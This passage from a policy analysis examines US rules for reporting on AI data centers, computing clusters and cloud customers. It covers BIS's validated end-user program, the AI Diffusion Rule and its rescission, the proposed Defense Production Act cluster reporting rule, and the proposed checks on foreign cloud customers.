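Applicants had to list their current and potential customers, "absent a legal prohibition or other such exceptional circumstances". They had to submit a technology control plan describing how much computing each end use required. A cloud provider had to explain how it identified its tenants and controlled their access. Other parts of the application covered logging and monitoring, network design, and any dealings with companies on US blacklists. Applicants also had to agree to on-site reviews by US officials.

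The request for potential customers' names is unusual, since a provider's billing records don't contain them. But if BIS had those names before the chips shipped, it could object to a customer in advance.

After approval, the data center had to report by July 15 on the first half of the year and by January 15 on the second half. The report had to include, "as appropriate":

- an inventory of the controlled items received
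- the dates they arrived and who received them
- a description of how the data center's computing was being used
- a list of current customers "with a description of their utilization".

The last item covers customers' names and utilization but omits the third part of a tenant report, the capacity allocated to each customer. The inventory would give BIS the total number of accelerators, but a data center could describe what each customer did without saying how many accelerators that customer had.

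BIS also did not define utilization. A cloud provider could have described a customer's utilization as "trains language models" or as "4,000 accelerators, in use 90% of the time". Only the second would help BIS estimate the size of a training run, and it would still be unclear which measure of utilization the 90% referred to. The rule also set no minimum customer size, so a provider with thousands of small accounts might have had to list them all. BIS could have settled these points in the approval letter for each data center, since the rule's introduction left the contents of the reports to those letters.

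#### Reporting in exchange for chips

No data center had to join. If BIS turned down an application, the data center could still receive chips under ordinary licenses. A company that joined accepted the reports as one of the conditions for faster and more predictable deliveries. BIS could revise, suspend or revoke its status.

BIS has used that last power against other members of the program. In 2024, the program covered the Chinese factories of the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Export Compliance Daily. A 2025 rule, BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China*, shortened the program's list for China, and neither company was on it by May 2026.

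This way of obtaining information depends on the license requirement, because an exporter that needs no license gains nothing from the program. The Federal Register text released members from an item's conditions once it no longer needed a license, although BIS could still review the records of past shipments. BIS would therefore lose information whenever it relaxed its controls on an older chip or a friendly country.

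The rule also covered only chips that left the United States. Its reports could have shown whether someone was training a frontier model in Riyadh, but they would not have covered the Abilene campus or any other domestic site where OpenAI, Anthropic or Google trains models.

### What the January 2025 amendment removed

On January 15, 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a license to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions that depended on the destination and the buyer. It also split the data center program in two, as the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains. Companies from the United States and certain allied countries could become universal validated end users, which needed only one authorization to build data centers almost anywhere.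 Companies from any country not under an arms embargo could become national validated end users, which needed a separate authorization for each country.

The amendment changed what each group had to disclose about its customers. The table compares the October 2024 text with the version still on BIS's website in May 2026. The entries on applications come from BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748*, which lists what an application must contain.

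| | October 2024, all data centers | January 2025, universal | January 2025, national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer list in the application | Current and potential | None | Current and potential |
| Plan of computing needed for each end use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chip inventory, twice a year | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the computing is used, twice a year | Yes | No | No |
| Current customers, twice a year | Names and utilization | None | Names only |

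A large American cloud company with universal status would no longer have had to name any customers, and a holder of national status could have sent BIS only a list of customer names. BIS would have seen a plan for each data center's computing when a company applied, but would not have received routine reports on what happened afterwards.

#### Counting chips instead

The amended program relied on quantity limits. BIS measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second times the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000.

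The holder of a national authorization could install up to 633 million TPP in one country in early 2025, equal to about 40,000 H100s. The limit rose every quarter, to 5.064 billion TPP in 2027, or about 317,000 H100s. Even the 2027 limit is less than a third of Abilene's computing capacity today. American companies with a universal authorization had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. Companies from allied countries with the same authorization could put no more than 25% of theirs outside the allied group, and no more than 7% in any one country outside it.

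BIS needed chip counts to check these limits. Its *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, which contains the program's detailed guidelines, required a company to file a separate report each February 1 and August 1. The company had to account for its chips at each facility, including those of its parent and subsidiaries, and give its total computing power.

This report might have covered more computing in the United States than the customer reports did, because BIS can't tell whether a company keeps half its computing there without knowing how much it has there. If Oracle had taken universal status, it would apparently have had to include Abilene's accelerators in its February and August reports. BIS would then have known the number and type of chips on the campus, but Oracle would not have had to mention OpenAI.

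#### Usage logs and a limit on training

The amendment moved utilization from routine reporting to record keeping. Supplement 10 required companies to keep logs and other records of usage, to investigate their end users continually, and to keep the related records for five years. BIS could ask to see these records.

Another guideline made this gap noticeable. Without permission from BIS, a program member could not train the most advanced class of AI models outside the United States and the allied group, or rent out computers for such training to a company headquartered elsewhere. It could run finished models for those customers and do fine-tuning that used up to 25% of the operations in the original training.

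A cloud provider would have found the 25% limit hard to enforce. It would have needed to know how many operations the original training used, and that training may have taken place on another company's machines years earlier. The provider would have had to take the model developer's word for the number. It had to notify BIS of any violation it discovered, but its regular reports would not have given BIS the facts to check for violations it missed.

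### From non-enforcement to formal rescission

Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. On May 13, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and that it had told its staff not to enforce it in the meantime. It promised a replacement "in the future", according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025).

The announcement did not change the text of the regulations. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule remained legally in effect until Commerce finished removing it. GAO counted reporting among the duties that the non-enforcement policy had suspended in practice. It also decided that the policy was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

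Removing the rule took another year and a half. BIS sent a draft to the White House for review on February 26, 2026 and withdrew it in mid-March (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). In June 2026, the regulations still required companies with national status to submit a customer list twice a year, with a report due on July 15, even though BIS had told its staff to ignore the rule. Other chip controls continued to apply, and the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) warned exporters not to treat the non-enforcement policy as a blanket safe harbor.

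The formal rescission came in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The rule amends the part of the regulations that contains the data center program, but BIS's summary does not mention the program or its customer reports. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the rule removes "most" of the AI Diffusion Rule.

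These descriptions therefore leave it unclear whether any customer report is still required. If BIS simply reversed the January 2025 amendment, the October 2024 wording would return, including the description of each customer's utilization. BIS could instead have kept the amended version or abolished the data center program. If the program still exists, a Gulf data center would still benefit from approval, because the new rule keeps the license requirement for that region.

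#### No data center on the list

BIS expected ten applications when it created the program. Every company on BIS's online list of validated end users in May 2026 had the older, general type of authorization. The list included AMD, Applied Materials and Boeing's joint venture in China, and one General Electric company in India.

This is good evidence that the program was little used, but it doesn't prove that BIS never approved a data center, because under the January 2025 text a company could use its approval letter to receive chips before BIS updated the list. Applicants also had little time under either version of the rules. The original version lasted about three months, and four months after that BIS was no longer enforcing its replacement.

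As a result, there is no known completed customer report from the program. Nobody outside the government can say whether BIS would have accepted "trains language models" as a description of utilization, or whether customers would have agreed to appear on the list.

### A landlord whose tenant imports the chips

The program was simplest for a company that owned its building and its chips. Suppose instead that a landlord in Saudi Arabia leases 42 megawatts to a cloud company, which imports 20,000 accelerators similar to those at Abilene. An AI developer rents 16,000 of them, a reseller rents 3,800 and a bank rents 200.

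The October 2024 rule fit this arrangement poorly. It allowed chips to be used only at the end user's "own facility". In the general program, BIS also accepted a facility over which the end user had "effective control", which would describe a leased hall quite well. BIS left those words out of the data center version, so on a strict reading, the cloud company could not have used the data center program in a rented building. The landlord would also have been an odd applicant, since it would neither import nor use the chips.

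In January 2025 BIS made the owner of the chips, in this case the cloud company, the applicant. If a different company operated the computers, it needed its own authorization. This requirement probably did not cover the landlord, because the text refers to the operator of the "advanced compute", not of the building. However, BIS kept the words "own facility", so it was still unclear how the rules applied to a rented hall.

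The landlord would still have had some paperwork. If the owner of the chips could not vouch for compliance with every guideline by itself, it had to identify the other companies involved and get written assurances from them. For example, the guidelines banned windows in the main server areas and required either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. In a leased building, the landlord may be the only company able to give these assurances.

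The next table assumes that BIS accepted the rented hall. Its last row shows what each company would know about utilization, whether or not BIS required it.

| | Landlord | Cloud company | AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to BIS | No | Yes, as owner of the chips | No |
| Gives assurances | For the building and its guards | For everything else | None directly to BIS |
| Files reports | No | Yes | No |
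| Can describe utilization | Power drawn by the hall | Hours rented by each customer and power drawn by each server | Accelerator time in use, useful arithmetic and the model being trained |

The cloud company could have answered the October 2024 questions fairly well. It knows from its invoices that the developer has 80% of the accelerators. But if it rents them out as bare-metal servers, it might have to ask the developer what they are used for.

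BIS would have had more trouble with the reseller. The reseller is the cloud company's customer, and the rule did not explicitly require the cloud company to list the reseller's own customers. So 19% of the accelerators in this example could appear under the reseller's name, with no indication of who uses them. BIS might have insisted on more information in an approval letter, and the duty to investigate end users in the 2025 guidelines also gave it some grounds to ask.

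Neither version requires the landlord to report, so BIS loses a useful check. At the same power per chip as in Abilene, 20,000 accelerators need up to 41 megawatts. With a typical load of 60 to 80%, the landlord's meter should read between 25 and 33 megawatts. If it read 12 megawatts for several months, BIS could ask whether half the chips had been left in boxes or shipped to another country. The machines might just be idle, but the reading would come from someone other than the company BIS was checking.

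Under the amended rule, applicants for national status had to explain how they could verify that chips had not left the country. BIS gave the example of measuring how long signals take to travel between the chips and nearby secure servers. A landlord's power readings could have supplemented these measurements at almost no cost.

### Conditions on other chip exports

BIS can also attach reporting conditions to ordinary licenses. It generally keeps individual licenses confidential, so the regulations alone don't show what a buyer in Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, for example, has promised to report about its customers. The lack of a published customer report for those countries is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

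The conditions in published rules are easier to compare. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved license applications for certain chips going to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Among other conditions, the recipient must have "sufficient security procedures" and the chips must undergo independent performance testing in the United States (BIS, 2026).

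The November 2026 rule requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. BIS is again offering easier access to chips in return for information, but this time it will get the information from the seller. A chip exporter knows how many accelerators it shipped and who received them, but it doesn't need to know who rents them a year later.

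The new rule relies mainly on companies to check their own customers. Data center operators must investigate who owns and controls their customers, because supplying a lot of computing to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries now requires a license. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s, and notes that capacity across several linked data centers can count toward it. To comply, a cloud provider will need to know how much capacity each customer based in those countries has. The October 2024 report would have collected much the same facts, but the duty to check customers does not require companies to send BIS a list of them.

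### Objections from operators and host governments

Colocation companies can object that they don't have the information. The European Data Centre Association (EUDCA) has made this complaint about the European Union's reporting scheme, which requires colocation operators to supply figures on their customers' computing equipment and data traffic. The objection has less force against the US program, because BIS placed the duty on the company that owned or used the chips. A cloud provider already has its customers' names and rental hours. It could fairly object to describing what happens on bare-metal servers, but BIS could solve this by asking for the number of accelerators and hours rented instead of an undefined "description".

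Confidentiality is a harder problem. A list of potential customers would be valuable to competitors, and many customers would not want their names in a foreign government's files. The exemption for a "legal prohibition" would help an operator whose national law forbids disclosure, but probably not one bound only by a confidentiality agreement. The exemption appeared only in the application rules, so for the semiannual reports an operator would have had to rely on the words "as appropriate".

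BIS could have reduced the damage with a size threshold. Asking only about customers with more than 12 million TPP would have excluded the bank in the Saudi example, whose 200 accelerators come to about 8 million TPP, assuming the speed of 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second used earlier for Abilene. The developer and the reseller, which together rent 99% of the machines, would remain on the list. BIS would lose little useful information if its purpose were to find frontier training, although a threshold might miss a customer that split its rentals among several companies.

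The paperwork was also heavier than the official estimate suggests. The Federal Register notice gives 29.4 minutes per submission, a figure carried over from BIS's existing licensing system. That is implausibly short for an application with a cybersecurity plan, a customer list and a computing budget for every end use, and the notice gives no separate estimate for the twice-yearly reports. But a company importing hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips can afford a compliance department, and faster delivery might easily repay the cost.

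Host governments have different concerns, because their own ministries, hospitals and armed forces might be customers of the data center. Under the program, the US government would have received these customers' names and its officials could have inspected the site. BIS could answer that it asked for the host government's assurances and that the data center had chosen to apply. But a country that wants the best AI chips and has no equally good supplier elsewhere does not have an entirely free choice.

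The January 2025 amendment made the politics worse by treating companies differently according to where they came from. A local cloud provider had to disclose its customers' names, but an American competitor in the same city with universal status did not. To a host government, this would look like a commercial advantage for American firms, even if the US could defend it on the grounds that its authorities can obtain an American company's records through US courts. The Commerce Department later gave a similar reason for abandoning the entire AI Diffusion Rule, saying that it had harmed relations with dozens of countries by reducing them to "second-tier status", as quoted by Kharon.

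The October 2024 version avoided that grievance because every approved data center had to file the same kind of report. BIS would also have learned more about large American cloud companies, which probably rent out more AI computing abroad than any local firm.

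## The proposed US reporting rule for large computing clusters

The US government could not use export rules to find out who was using a domestic data center, so the Biden administration turned to the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industry to prepare for the national defense. In Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023, President Biden told the Commerce Department to require reports from anyone with a very large computing cluster, meaning a set of machines networked fast enough to work on one job together. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a detailed rule in September 2024. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule.

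### What the order and the first survey covered

The order's cluster clause, published in the Code of Federal Regulations, required companies, individuals and other organizations that "acquire, develop, or possess" a large cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. The clause did not mention customers or utilization, so the report would have been the same whether the cluster's chips were busy or idle. A separate clause covered cloud providers whose foreign customers trained large models, and Commerce proposed a rule on that subject in January 2024.

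Commerce had 90 days to impose the reporting requirement, and BIS issued a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline. According to the proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), BIS surveyed companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop "dual-use foundation models", which are general-purpose AI models that have at least tens of billions of parameters and could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. A company that owned a large cluster but trained no models of its own would not have fit that description. Even so, the White House said in January 2024 that Commerce was requiring reports on large clusters as well as on models. The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) thinks the White House was referring to this survey.

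The survey's questions seem to have been mostly about models. SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, asked BIS to improve the questions on performance benchmarks, outside evaluators and pauses in development. It mentioned no questions about a cluster's customers. This is only indirect evidence, since SIIA was suggesting changes and had no reason to describe the whole survey.

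### The threshold in chips

The proposed rule covered a cluster if it had networking faster than 300 gigabits per second and could theoretically perform more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second for AI training. The order's temporary criteria used the same computing threshold but a lower networking threshold of 100 gigabits per second.

BIS specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. It also excluded sparsity, a feature that lets a chip skip some multiplications by zero and can double its advertised speed. It did not say which number format to use, although chips run faster with shorter numbers. The table uses the chip speeds and power needs given earlier for H100s and for the accelerators at Abilene.

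| Chip and number format | Peak operations per second, one chip | Chips needed for 10<sup>20</sup> | Power for the computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 10<sup>15</sup> | 100,000 | 140 MW |
| H100, 8-bit | 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 50,000 | 70 MW |
| Abilene's chips, 16-bit | 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 40,000 | 82 MW |
| Abilene's chips, 8-bit | 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 20,000 | 41 MW |
| Abilene's chips, 4-bit | 10<sup>16</sup> | 10,000 | 21 MW |

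A cloud company with 30,000 of Abilene's accelerators would have had to report its cluster if it counted 8-bit operations (1.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> per second), but not if it counted 16-bit operations (7.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> per second). The phrase "for AI training" favors the 8-bit count if, as Epoch AI believes, most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers. BIS could have avoided this ambiguity by using total processing performance, its own measure for chip exports, which is about the same in either format.

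Companies tend to advertise the highest speed figure available. Oracle announced a cluster of 800,000 GPUs with a speed of 16 zettaflops, or 1.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations per second, which is 160 times the threshold. heise online's *Zettascale10* points out that this is the speed for 4-bit numbers. It works out to 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> per GPU, twice the 4-bit figure in the table, so Oracle probably included sparsity as well. If all the GPUs were like those at Abilene, the cluster would reach 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> with 16-bit numbers and without sparsity, which is 20 times the threshold.

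That cluster, which will include Abilene, also extends across several data centers. The order's temporary definition counted only machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter", but BIS left those words out of its proposal. Oracle might therefore have had to report all 800,000 GPUs as one cluster, if the links between the sites were fast enough and qualified as "data center networking". Reporting them together would have helped BIS with training runs that use more than one campus.

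The networking threshold was also unclear, because BIS did not say whether the 300 gigabits per second applied to each cable, each accelerator or each server. A server with eight accelerators, each on its own 100-gigabit link, has 800 gigabits per second in total, so it would exceed the threshold only if the threshold applied to each server.

BIS estimated in September 2024 that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters. The number would probably be higher now if BIS had kept the cluster threshold unchanged. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading systems had been doubling every nine months. At that rate, it would increase eightfold from September 2024 to December 2026. The Abilene campus is now at ten times the threshold when its performance is measured with 16-bit numbers, and one of its buildings alone exceeds it.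 However, the order required Commerce to update the thresholds regularly, and BIS expected the updates to limit the number of companies covered.

### From the quarterly notice to BIS's questions

A company would have had to email BIS by the 15th of January, April, July and October if it was engaged in an "applicable activity" or planned to start one in the next six months. The applicable activities were training a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster above the threshold. The law firm Steptoe read the proposal as allowing a fairly general notice with no standard format.

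BIS would then have sent the company its questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. It would have had 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven to clarify one. The proposal set no deadline for BIS to send the questions. A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

The six-month outlook was important because a cluster can finish a large training run between two notices. A cluster at the threshold that uses 40% of its capacity for useful arithmetic reaches 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 29 days. Suppose a company decided in late April to rent such a cluster and trained a model on it throughout June. It would have told BIS on July 15 and answered BIS's questions in mid-August at the earliest. If it had planned the run before April 15, BIS would have known in advance.

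BIS listed four topics that its questions would have to address:

- the training and development of dual-use foundation models, and how the company protects that work
- who owns and holds the models' weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), and how the company protects them
- the results of tests for dangerous capabilities and other flaws
- other information on the models' safety and reliability, "or activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security".

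Every topic on BIS's list is about models, except for the end of the fourth. None expressly covers who rents a cluster, how much of it each customer has or how heavily they use it. The list also omits the order's requests for a cluster's location and total computing power, although BIS repeats them in its introduction to the rule. If Oracle had given notice of the Abilene cluster, the topics would have been mostly about OpenAI's models.

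BIS could still have asked about tenants, because it said that its questions "may not be limited to" the four topics, and a customer could be a national security concern. But a company could not have known in advance that BIS would ask, so it would have had no reason to arrange for its customers to supply the information. BIS could also have asked about customers explicitly, as it did weeks later in its October 2024 rule for data centers abroad, which required a list of current customers and a description of their utilization.

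### Who possesses a rented cluster

The proposal defined twelve terms but left "possession" undefined. This omission matters a lot at a site like Abilene, where different companies own the building, the machines and the models, but little where one company owns all three.

| Company | Its hold on the machines | Would it report the cluster? |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord, such as Crusoe | Supplies the building, power and security | Probably not |
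| Tenant that buys and runs its own servers, such as Oracle | Owns and controls them | Yes, because it acquires the cluster |
| Cloud customer that rents a whole cluster for years, such as OpenAI | Has the only use of them | Unclear |
| Cloud customer that rents a few servers in a large cluster | Uses them for hours or months | No |
| AI developer that leases chips from a finance company | Controls them but does not own them | Probably, and so might the finance company |

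The landlord has the strongest case for being exempt from the rule. A tenant normally takes possession of the space it leases, and the proposal defined a cluster as computing hardware, which the landlord of a wholesale building neither owns nor operates. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), describes the rule as a requirement for leading AI developers and cloud providers, so the agency apparently did not have landlords in mind. Still, Crusoe was arguably "developing" a cluster when it designed each building for up to 50,000 accelerators on one network.

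Leaving landlords out would have deprived BIS of a check on the other reports and an early warning of big new sites. A landlord often knows about such a site well over six months in advance, because it has to build the site and find the power. It could have given BIS the tenant's name, the number of megawatts and the expected opening date.

OpenAI's position depends on how much control counts as possession. A company that is the only user of a bare-metal cluster for several years controls the machines much as a lessee would, but Oracle keeps custody of them and repairs them. OpenAI would have had to report its large training runs in any case, but neither the order nor the proposal expressly required a developer to name the cluster it used. BIS might have received one notice from Oracle about a cluster in Texas and another from OpenAI about a training run, and would have had to ask whether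 the run used that cluster.

Duplicate reports were also likely. Some of Oracle's customers buy GPUs themselves and supply them to Oracle, so the customer acquires the cluster and Oracle possesses it. If both reported it, BIS would count the machines twice when adding up the totals. BIS could have found most duplicates by comparing locations and chip inventories, or it could have assigned the duty to one company. It took the second approach in the January 2025 version of its export program, which required the owner of the chips to apply.

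The rule's gaps would have been harder to fix. Suppose two companies each own 25,000 accelerators in one Abilene building, on the same network. The whole cluster performs 1.25 × 10<sup>20</sup> 16-bit operations per second, but each company has acquired only half of that capacity, which is below the threshold. Both might conclude that they had nothing to report. A company could also own ten separate clusters just below the threshold and not have to report any of them to BIS unless it used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a model.

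It was also unclear whether the proposal covered existing clusters. The order covered anyone who possessed a cluster, but the proposal covered only those "coming into possession" of one. Elsewhere in the proposal, however, BIS wrote that companies that had already developed clusters would have to submit information every quarter. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the country's largest business lobby, asked whether a company had to keep reporting a cluster it had already reported. If not, BIS would have had a list of new clusters but no regular updates about who was using them.

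Some foreign companies would also have been exempt. Steptoe noted that the proposal covered the foreign branches of US companies but did not mention their subsidiaries, so a cluster owned by a US company's Irish subsidiary would apparently not have been covered. Steptoe also read the definition of who must report as including entities located in the United States, but the text covers only an "individual" on the basis of location alone. A company organized abroad might therefore have been able to own a cluster in Texas without reporting it.

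### What commenters wanted to change

BIS accepted comments until October 11, 2024. Business groups mostly objected to the frequency of the reports. The Chamber of Commerce recommended annual reports, and SIIA preferred reports once or twice a year. In *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association*, CCIA also preferred reports once or twice a year and asked for 60 days to answer BIS's questions. CCIA proposed that a company with no changes to a cluster only have to confirm that the cluster was still running. The business groups also thought BIS's estimate of the burden, 5,000 hours a year in total or about 333 hours for each of 15 companies, was far too low.

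Groups concerned with the risks of AI generally wanted reports at least as often as BIS had proposed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI 2024) considered quarterly notices about right and argued that anything less frequent than every six months would be insufficient. It also wanted companies to report unexpected developments between notices, for example within one business week. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) made a similar suggestion in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported the quarterly schedule and agreed with BIS that reporting would cost little compared with running a large cluster.

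The business groups' objection is more convincing for models than for clusters. The Chamber of Commerce listed the staff who would have to contribute, and most of them worked on building and testing models, legal matters or forecasts of customer demand. A cloud company already knows each cluster's address and chip count, and which customers it bills. It could report these every quarter with little trouble, even if BIS asked about safety tests only once a year. Forecasts would be harder to report, because a cloud company's plans for new clusters depend on what its customers say they will need, and they may change their minds.

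#### Adding customers and usage

MIRI came closest to proposing a tenant report. It asked BIS to add a fifth topic on the "location, capabilities, usage, and security" of clusters. Companies would report the types and numbers of chips in each cluster, the network connecting them, total power use and any expansion plans. They would also submit customer-verification data for clients that bought significant amounts of computing, including some below the reporting threshold, since a customer might be trying to stay under it.

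MIRI also asked for the share of each cluster's use that went to training, inference and non-AI work. It acknowledged that providers would have to know what their customers were doing, which would probably mean relying on what customers declared. MIRI's list also omits the capacity allocated to each customer. BIS would have known who the big customers were and, for example, that 60% of a cluster's use was for training, but not which customers had done the training.

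The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024) proposed spreading the reporting duty across several kinds of company and creating a national registry of large clusters and the individual GPUs in them. Data centers would report the types and numbers of their chips, and chipmakers would report large purchases and who the buyers were. AI developers would report which hardware they had used to train a model, which would have let BIS connect Oracle's cluster to OpenAI's training run. Providers would also verify their large domestic customers and record what those customers intended to use the computing for.

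BIS could have checked several sources on the same chips for contradictions. But the institute used "data centers" and "cloud providers" interchangeably. A colocation landlord runs a data center but usually can't count the chips in it, so the institute's rule would have needed a separate, shorter form for landlords.

The institute also suggested that 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second might be a better threshold than 10<sup>20</sup>. It calculated that a cluster at BIS's threshold could train a 10<sup>26</sup>-operation model in 11 days, and that one a tenth as fast would need about a quarter of a year. Both figures assume that the chips run at top speed. If only 40% of that capacity went to useful arithmetic, the smaller cluster would take more than nine months. Just 2,000 accelerators of the kind used at Abilene would reach the lower threshold, counting 8-bit operations, so BIS would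 have had to deal with many more companies.

In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar (2024) objected to any use of computing power as a trigger for reporting. She argued that a model trained with less computing could be more dangerous than a larger one, and that BIS should base its thresholds on performance. This is a serious objection to the threshold for models, but it is weaker for clusters, because the number and speed of the chips are known before training begins, when there is no model to test.

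None of the three business groups asked whether a landlord would count as possessing its tenants' machines. They may have thought the answer was obviously no.

### Confidentiality under the Defense Production Act

BIS promised to treat everything companies submitted as confidential under section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act. The section prohibits the government from publishing or disclosing the information unless the president determines that withholding it is "contrary to the national defense". This exception does not require the company's consent. The proposal gave no examples of when a president might use it and mentioned no way for a company to object.

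SIIA, CCIA and the Chamber of Commerce wanted further assurance that nobody could obtain the reports under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request federal records. Agencies can normally refuse such a request when a law forbids disclosure, so BIS could probably have given this assurance easily.

The objections about data theft were stronger. BIS planned to receive the quarterly notices by email, and SIIA warned that someone who broke into an inbox could find both an encrypted attachment and the separate message with its password. SIIA recommended an isolated system with strict access controls and asked BIS to collect no more data than it needed. The Center for AI Policy, which otherwise praised the process, suggested an encrypted file-sharing platform.

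A list of tenants would have made these precautions more important. MIRI proposed several levels of secrecy and suggested that the locations of model weights probably belong in the highest. A landlord's report that an AI developer had leased a building might reveal roughly where the developer kept its weights. This would hardly matter at Abilene, since Oracle and OpenAI have publicized the campus, but other developers keep their sites secret.

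Strict confidentiality also makes it harder to share information outside BIS. MIRI wanted BIS to share the results of dangerous-capability tests with the US AI Safety Institute, another part of the Commerce Department. IAPS asked for clear criteria for passing safety information to other organizations, and suggested that BIS might eventually act as a clearinghouse. The proposal did not explain how the ban on disclosure would apply to such sharing. Publishing statistics would also have been difficult. The survey would have covered at most 15 companies, so even a national total could have helped one of them estimate a rival's computing power.

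### What remained after the order's revocation

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, removing the instruction that BIS's proposal was meant to carry out. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, now marks the order as defunct. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) shows that the Commerce Department's agenda still listed the proposal under "Final Rule Stage" in September 2025, though possibly only because nobody had removed it.

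The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act. The act allows the president to obtain information from "any person" by regulation, subpoena or other means, including for studies of whether US industry can support the national defense. BIS had used this power to survey other industries long before the order. The agency could presumably also use it to ask cloud companies about their customers, or landlords about their tenants, if it could show a connection to the national defense.

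Most of the act, however, expires unless Congress renews it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four sections that do not expire, and section 705, which contains both the power to collect information and the confidentiality rule, is not one of them. A defense bill passed in December 2025 extended the act to September 30, 2026, according to *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

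The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a bill, H.R. 7688, that would extend the Defense Production Act to 2031. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026. The summary mentions new information about how government agencies plan to use the act, but no reports on computing clusters.

The government has kept using the act since the September deadline, which suggests that Congress renewed it in some form. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* reported on plans to spend money under the act in October 2026. In November, according to Newsroom America, BIS and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers on obstacles to industrial 3D printing.

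BIS could send a similar survey to the operators of large data centers without waiting for a new AI law, but a later administration could drop it just as easily. In October 2024, three months before the order was revoked, the Center for AI Policy urged Congress to authorize the reporting requirements explicitly.

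## US cloud customer checks and the Chinese company using chips in Jakarta

BIS's proposed reporting rule for large clusters mostly covered models. In January 2024, BIS had separately proposed requiring US cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report any who might be training a large AI model. That proposal has apparently gone no further.

In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, an AI startup in Shanghai, was using about 2,300 advanced Nvidia chips in Jakarta, although US rules barred Nvidia from selling them to China. The January 2024 rule would not have covered this, because an Indonesian company owned the machines and rented them out.

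### What the January 2024 rule would have required

The proposal was meant to carry out two executive orders. President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on January 19, 2021, the day before his first term ended. It targeted foreign hackers who rent American servers, attack someone, and move to other servers before investigators can identify them. Executive Order 14110, which also led to the cluster rule, also addressed foreigners who rent computers to train AI models that could help with such attacks. The details are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

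Each US provider would write a customer identification program, similar to banks' know-your-customer checks. For every account, the provider would collect the customer's name, address, means and source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers, and the IP addresses from which the customer used the account. BIS did not ask for national identification numbers, because public comments had persuaded it that checking them would be too burdensome.

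The provider would then have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and foreign "beneficial owners". A beneficial owner was anyone who had substantial control over the customer or owned at least 25% of it. This would have helped with shell companies, which are a weak point of tenant reports. However, the provider would not have had to verify American customers. It would have decided who was American from information it had not yet checked, and BIS asked commenters whether that information was good enough.

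The provider would have kept these customer files itself. BIS would have received a yearly certification that the provider had a program, and could have asked to inspect a written description of the program. In Heim and colleagues' terms, this was mostly record keeping.

#### Resellers and subsidiaries

The proposal treated American resellers as providers, with the same duties. BIS could not directly regulate foreign resellers, so a US provider would have had to require each foreign reseller to verify its own foreign customers, and to stop supplying any reseller that did not report foreign training runs. BIS's October 2024 program for data centers abroad had no such explicit rule.

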